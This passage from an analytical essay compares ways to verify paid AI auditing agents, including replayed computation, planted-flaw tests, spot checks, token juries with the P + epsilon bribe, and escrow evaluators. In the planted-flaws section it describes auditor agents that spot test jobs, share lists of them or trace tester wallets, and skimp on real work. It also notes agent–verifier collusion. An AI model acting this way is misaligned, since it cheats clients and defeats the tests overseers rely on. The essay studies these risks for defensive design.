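3. If the hashes match, the disagreement is in the second half. If not, it is in the first half.
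4. They divide the remaining part in the same way until only one step is left.
5. The contract runs this step and takes the stake of the side that got it wrong.

A dispute over a computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds to settle. One honest challenger is enough to expose a false result, and Ethereum scaling systems already use such dispute games. But somebody has to keep repeating the work in case a result is false, and clients have to wait until the challenge deadline before they can rely on a result.

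Language models complicate this because they usually choose each word partly at random. Fixing the random numbers helps, but computers also round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips can add numbers in different orders, and so can the same chip when it handles more requests at once. A tiny difference can change the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the texts then diverge. The dispute game would then punish an agent that ran the right model on the right input.

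A registry could require identical software and a fixed order of calculation, which tends to be slower and excludes some hardware. It could instead accept small numerical differences, but that would let a cheat run a version of the model that needs slightly less computation. Either way, the challenger needs the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models often keep secret. Like hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, re-execution can show only what ran, not whether the audit was good.

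### Tasks with known answers

A tester can instead hide a flaw in a program, pose as an ordinary client and hire the auditor to check it. This is more efficient than repeating random audits because every test program has a flaw and the tester knows where it is. If 5% of an auditor's jobs are tests and the auditor loses its stake when it misses the flaw, the necessary stake falls from $494 to $133.

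Careful auditors would still lose 67 cents per job on average, because they miss a tenth of the planted flaws. The tester can reduce this by hiding two unrelated flaws in each program and taking the stake only if the auditor misses both. A careful auditor fails 1% of these tests if its errors are independent. The stake is then 121 dollars and the average loss 6 cents.

All this depends on the tests looking like real jobs. An auditor that recognizes 80% of them can work carefully on those and skip everything else, so the stake would have to be about five times as large to deter it. Software can recognize tests well because all copies of an agent can share a list of programs they have seen. An auditor could also use the payment tracing that helps researchers find Sybil identities to find testers whose wallets share a funder. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn in *AgentReputation* that agents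 can overfit to known benchmarks, and call for newly generated tests.

Testers can check raters in the same way, by asking them to judge an audit that missed a planted flaw. But someone has to write the tests and keep the answers secret, and that person could sell the answers.

### Should checks replace peer prediction?

A registry that checks a few reports could use peer prediction for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) finds that adding peer prediction can make things worse. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants regrade a few.

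In Gao and colleagues' model, a rater can make an effort to get a high-quality signal or use a low-quality one that takes no effort, such as an essay's length. In the simplest case, the low-quality signal is unrelated to quality and the same for every rater. They prove that no payment rule based only on reports can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium, unless the designer knows how the signals are distributed.

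They then add a **spot check**. With probability $p$, a trusted evaluator also judges the item, and the rater's payment depends on how well the two reports match. Otherwise the rater receives either a fixed amount or a peer-prediction payment. With the fixed amount, honesty is the best choice whatever the other raters do, provided that

$$p\ge\frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of effort, $y_h$ is the average payment in a check for an honest report, and $y_l$ is the highest average payment a rater can get in a check without effort.

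Suppose judging an auditor costs a client one dollar, and the contract multiplies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments by 80. If the evaluator is as accurate as the clients, an honest client earns an average of 10 dollars when its report is checked, while a client that reports the result of a shared coin flip averages zero. Checking 10% of reports is therefore enough to cover the cost of judging.

Now suppose the contract also applies this payment between clients when there is no check. Honest clients average 10 dollars from one another, but clients that all follow the coin average 40. The honest group comes out ahead only if

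$$10-1\ge40(1-p),$$

so the registry has to check at least 77.5% of reports. Cutting the peer payments to a tenth lowers this to about 31%. Removing them brings it back to 10%.

Gao and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for a wide range of peer-prediction rules if raters have a low-effort signal that meets one condition. Without checks, and leaving effort aside, coordinating on this signal must be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty. They also report that fixed payments with spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

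The result concerns only the number of checks and treats payments as free, which suits grades or badges better than dollars. It compares how many checks are needed to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium, so if clients would be honest with one another anyway, peer prediction needs no checks. It doesn't cover rules that use a known prior, such as Miller and colleagues' original method. It also assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports, though Gao and colleagues suggest that a registry might do better by checking suspicious patterns more often.

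De Alfaro and colleagues combine the two methods differently, by arranging raters in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and raters in the lower layers receive peer-prediction payments. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks at the top are strong enough and raters know their layer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that a few checks suffice only if the penalties are harsh, and most applications can't charge raters. In the example above, a client can lose 80 dollars in a single check. In their simulation of 50 raters and 500 tasks, payments depended on a rater's rank and were never negative. At moderate effort, output agreement was as cost-effective as checking more than 60% of tasks, and correlated agreement nearly matched checking 50%.

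But the simulated raters always reported what they saw, so they couldn't coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Peer prediction may therefore be more worthwhile against lazy raters than against raters who coordinate, and anyone running an open registry has to expect both. The 2019 journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, dropped "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse" from its title.

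### Juries that reward the majority

A person can easily spot some failures that a smart contract can't detect, such as an audit report that describes last month's code. Token juries are meant for such cases. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, randomly selects jurors from people who have deposited its token. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those who don't lose part of their deposit. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury.

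UMA is an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world to smart contracts. Its best-known user is the betting site Polymarket. According to the security company OpenZeppelin, someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond. The answer stands if nobody disputes it before a deadline. Otherwise, UMA's token holders vote.

UMA calls this a Schelling point approach, after the idea that strangers can coordinate on an answer each expects the others to choose. It extends output agreement, which rewards people for giving matching answers, to a larger group. A juror who repeats the audit and finds a flaw that the first auditor missed may therefore lose money by voting honestly. Publishing the flaw before the vote would help, because the other jurors could then test it.

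### The bribe that costs nothing if it works

Suppose a careless auditor will lose its stake if most of 101 jurors vote "skipped". Jurors in the majority earn 10 dollars and the others earn nothing. The auditor promises 10.01 dollars to every juror who votes "careful", payable only if the majority votes "skipped". The table shows what a juror earns.

| | Juror votes "skipped" | Juror votes "careful" |
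|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "skipped" | 10 | 10.01 |
| Majority votes "careful" | 0 | 10 |

Voting "careful" pays more in both rows. If all jurors care only about money, they all vote "careful", and the auditor keeps its stake and owes nothing. Buterin (2015) credits the idea to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*, where $P$ is the normal reward and epsilon is the extra cent.

The bribe works only if the jurors believe the promise. At most 50 of them can end up in the minority, so a contract holding 500.50 dollars can guarantee the bribe and return the money afterwards. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) study similar contracts for bribing the validators who maintain a blockchain, and note that software can often verify whether a validator has done what the briber wanted. A public vote is at least as easy to verify. Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted doesn't help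 if they become public later.

Buterin considers three defences:

- **Larger deposits.** A juror who is in the minority in a close vote could lose a deposit of 1,000 dollars. The bribe must then exceed 1,010 dollars per juror, and the auditor needs about 50,500 dollars to guarantee it. It still gets this money back if the attack works, so the defence stops only attackers who can't raise that much.
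- **Judgement by later juries.** The next jury could decide which jurors to reward, so the attacker would have to corrupt every future jury as well. But if it actually pays to corrupt one distant jury, all earlier jurors have a reason to go along.
- **Splitting the vote.** Jurors could agree that 51% will vote honestly and 49% will collect the bribe. Each of the honest jurors would then gain by switching.

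The client could also make the opposite promise and pay jurors who vote "skipped" if the majority votes "careful". Every juror would then want to be in the minority. The verdict would be close to a coin toss, and one side would have to pay nearly half the jurors.

Each appeal forces the attacker to repeat its promise to a larger jury, but it also makes honest disputes more expensive. If every appeal roughly doubles the jury, from 3 to 7, 15 and 31 people, and jurors earn 10 dollars each, a dispute that goes through all three appeals costs 560 dollars in juror fees, which is hard to justify for a 10-dollar audit.

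The attack may be less effective in practice than in theory. Buterin notes that proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses to agree on new entries, has the same weakness and has survived, possibly because enough people are altruistic. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he describes the general problem that these systems can resist attackers only up to a certain size, and a larger attacker may succeed at no cost.

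### How disputes have gone so far

Most answers never reach a vote. In an undated post, UMA reports a dispute rate of 1.67% for more than 22,000 answers. OracleMangle, an anonymous site, counts 1,654 disputes among more than 164,000 markets between November 2023 and April 2026, or about 1%. A low dispute rate is reassuring when the question is who won a race, but for an audit it could just mean that nobody noticed a flaw the auditor missed.

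The voters are a bigger concern. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found voters had often bet on the markets they were judging, although UMA describes them as people without a direct stake in the outcome. A June 2026 copy of Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* shows 332 voters, 17 of whom held 93.8% of the committed votes, so a briber would need to persuade only some of those 17.

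Voters can also reject a correct answer on procedural grounds. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that in July 2025 they turned down an accurate race result because someone had proposed it too early. Much larger sums can depend on a vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* describes a 2026 market that went to a vote of token holders after challengers disputed two proposed answers. Voters would have less reason to cheat in disputes over cheap audits, but they would also have less reason to read the code.

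### Escrow with an evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow contract called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. For the audit, it would work as follows:

1. The client creates a job and names the auditor, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The client deposits 10 dollars, which it can't withdraw on its own.
3. The auditor submits a reference to its report, such as a hash.
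4. The evaluator approves the work and the contract pays the auditor, or it rejects the work and the client gets a refund.
5. If the evaluator does neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

The evaluator can be a third party, the client itself, or a contract that checks, for example, a zero-knowledge proof. A client that is its own evaluator can read the report, reject it and keep its money. A third party can also decide as it likes, since the draft has no appeals. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs, but a client may find the evaluator's reputation as hard to assess as the auditor's.

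The reference code also creates a bias toward approval, because it pays the evaluator's fee only for approvals. With a 5% fee, the evaluator earns 50 cents for approving the audit and nothing for rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove the bias, though 50 cents still wouldn't cover the cost of reading the code.

The draft recommends that implementations turn job outcomes into ERC-8004 feedback. This would link ratings to funded jobs. Almost no existing ratings have such a link. An owner could still fake a job by acting as client, auditor and evaluator under three addresses.

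BlockEden.xyz (2026), an infrastructure company, reports live versions on BNB Chain and Arbitrum. Participants in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* tested automated evaluators, including on a one-dollar job. In another trial, an evaluator approved a job although its confidence was too low to judge it, and a participant pointed out that evaluators have no way to abstain. These trials show that the payments work, but they don't measure how often evaluators are right.

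### Recording how someone checked the work

A score of 95 means more if an expert repeated the audit than if a simple scanner found nothing. Chishti and colleagues propose a framework that would record this difference. Every completed job produces an entry with the agent, the task, the result, the checking method and that method's strength. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. A policy engine uses the cards to choose agents, limit their access and set how much stake and checking they need.

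The framework's example compares two agents that could audit a contract holding $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate under expert review. The framework leaves out debugging and gives more weight to expert review, so the second agent ranks higher.

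The running example supports this preference. Suppose a scanner finds 20% of the flaws an auditor missed and an expert finds 90%. A careful auditor is about 18 times as likely as a careless one to get ten clean results if an expert checks, but only 1.7 times as likely if a scanner does.

In practice, a registry wouldn't know the 20% and 90% figures. Chishti and colleagues only rank methods by strength and leave measuring that strength to future research. They also acknowledge that agents and verifiers can collude, and suggest assigning verifiers at random. The two agents are invented, and the paper contains no experiment.

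### Comparing the options

The table estimates the cost for a 10-dollar audit, excluding the cost of stakes and mistaken penalties. It assumes that the registry repeats or plants 5% of jobs, that 1% of jobs go to a jury of three paid 10 dollars each, and that evaluators charge 5%.

| Method | Cost per job | Suitable tasks | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second audit | $0.50 | Work that an expert can repeat | Whoever selects the experts |
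| Re-execution | The computing cost of each repeat | Deterministic programs | Whoever specifies the software |
| Planted flaws | $0.53, plus preparation | Tasks with answers that testers can hide | The testers |
| Token jury | $0.30, more with appeals | Disputes with evidence that people can read | The largest token holders |
| Escrow with an evaluator | $0.50, or about $10 if it repeats the audit | Work that someone can judge on delivery | The evaluator of each job |

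For code audits, planted flaws and a modest stake look like the best value. The planted flaws catch careless work without waiting for a theft or relying on clients to notice anything. The registry has to trust its testers, but they can publish each planted flaw after the test so anyone can verify that the auditor missed it. It would be much harder to detect a tester who warned a favoured auditor in advance.
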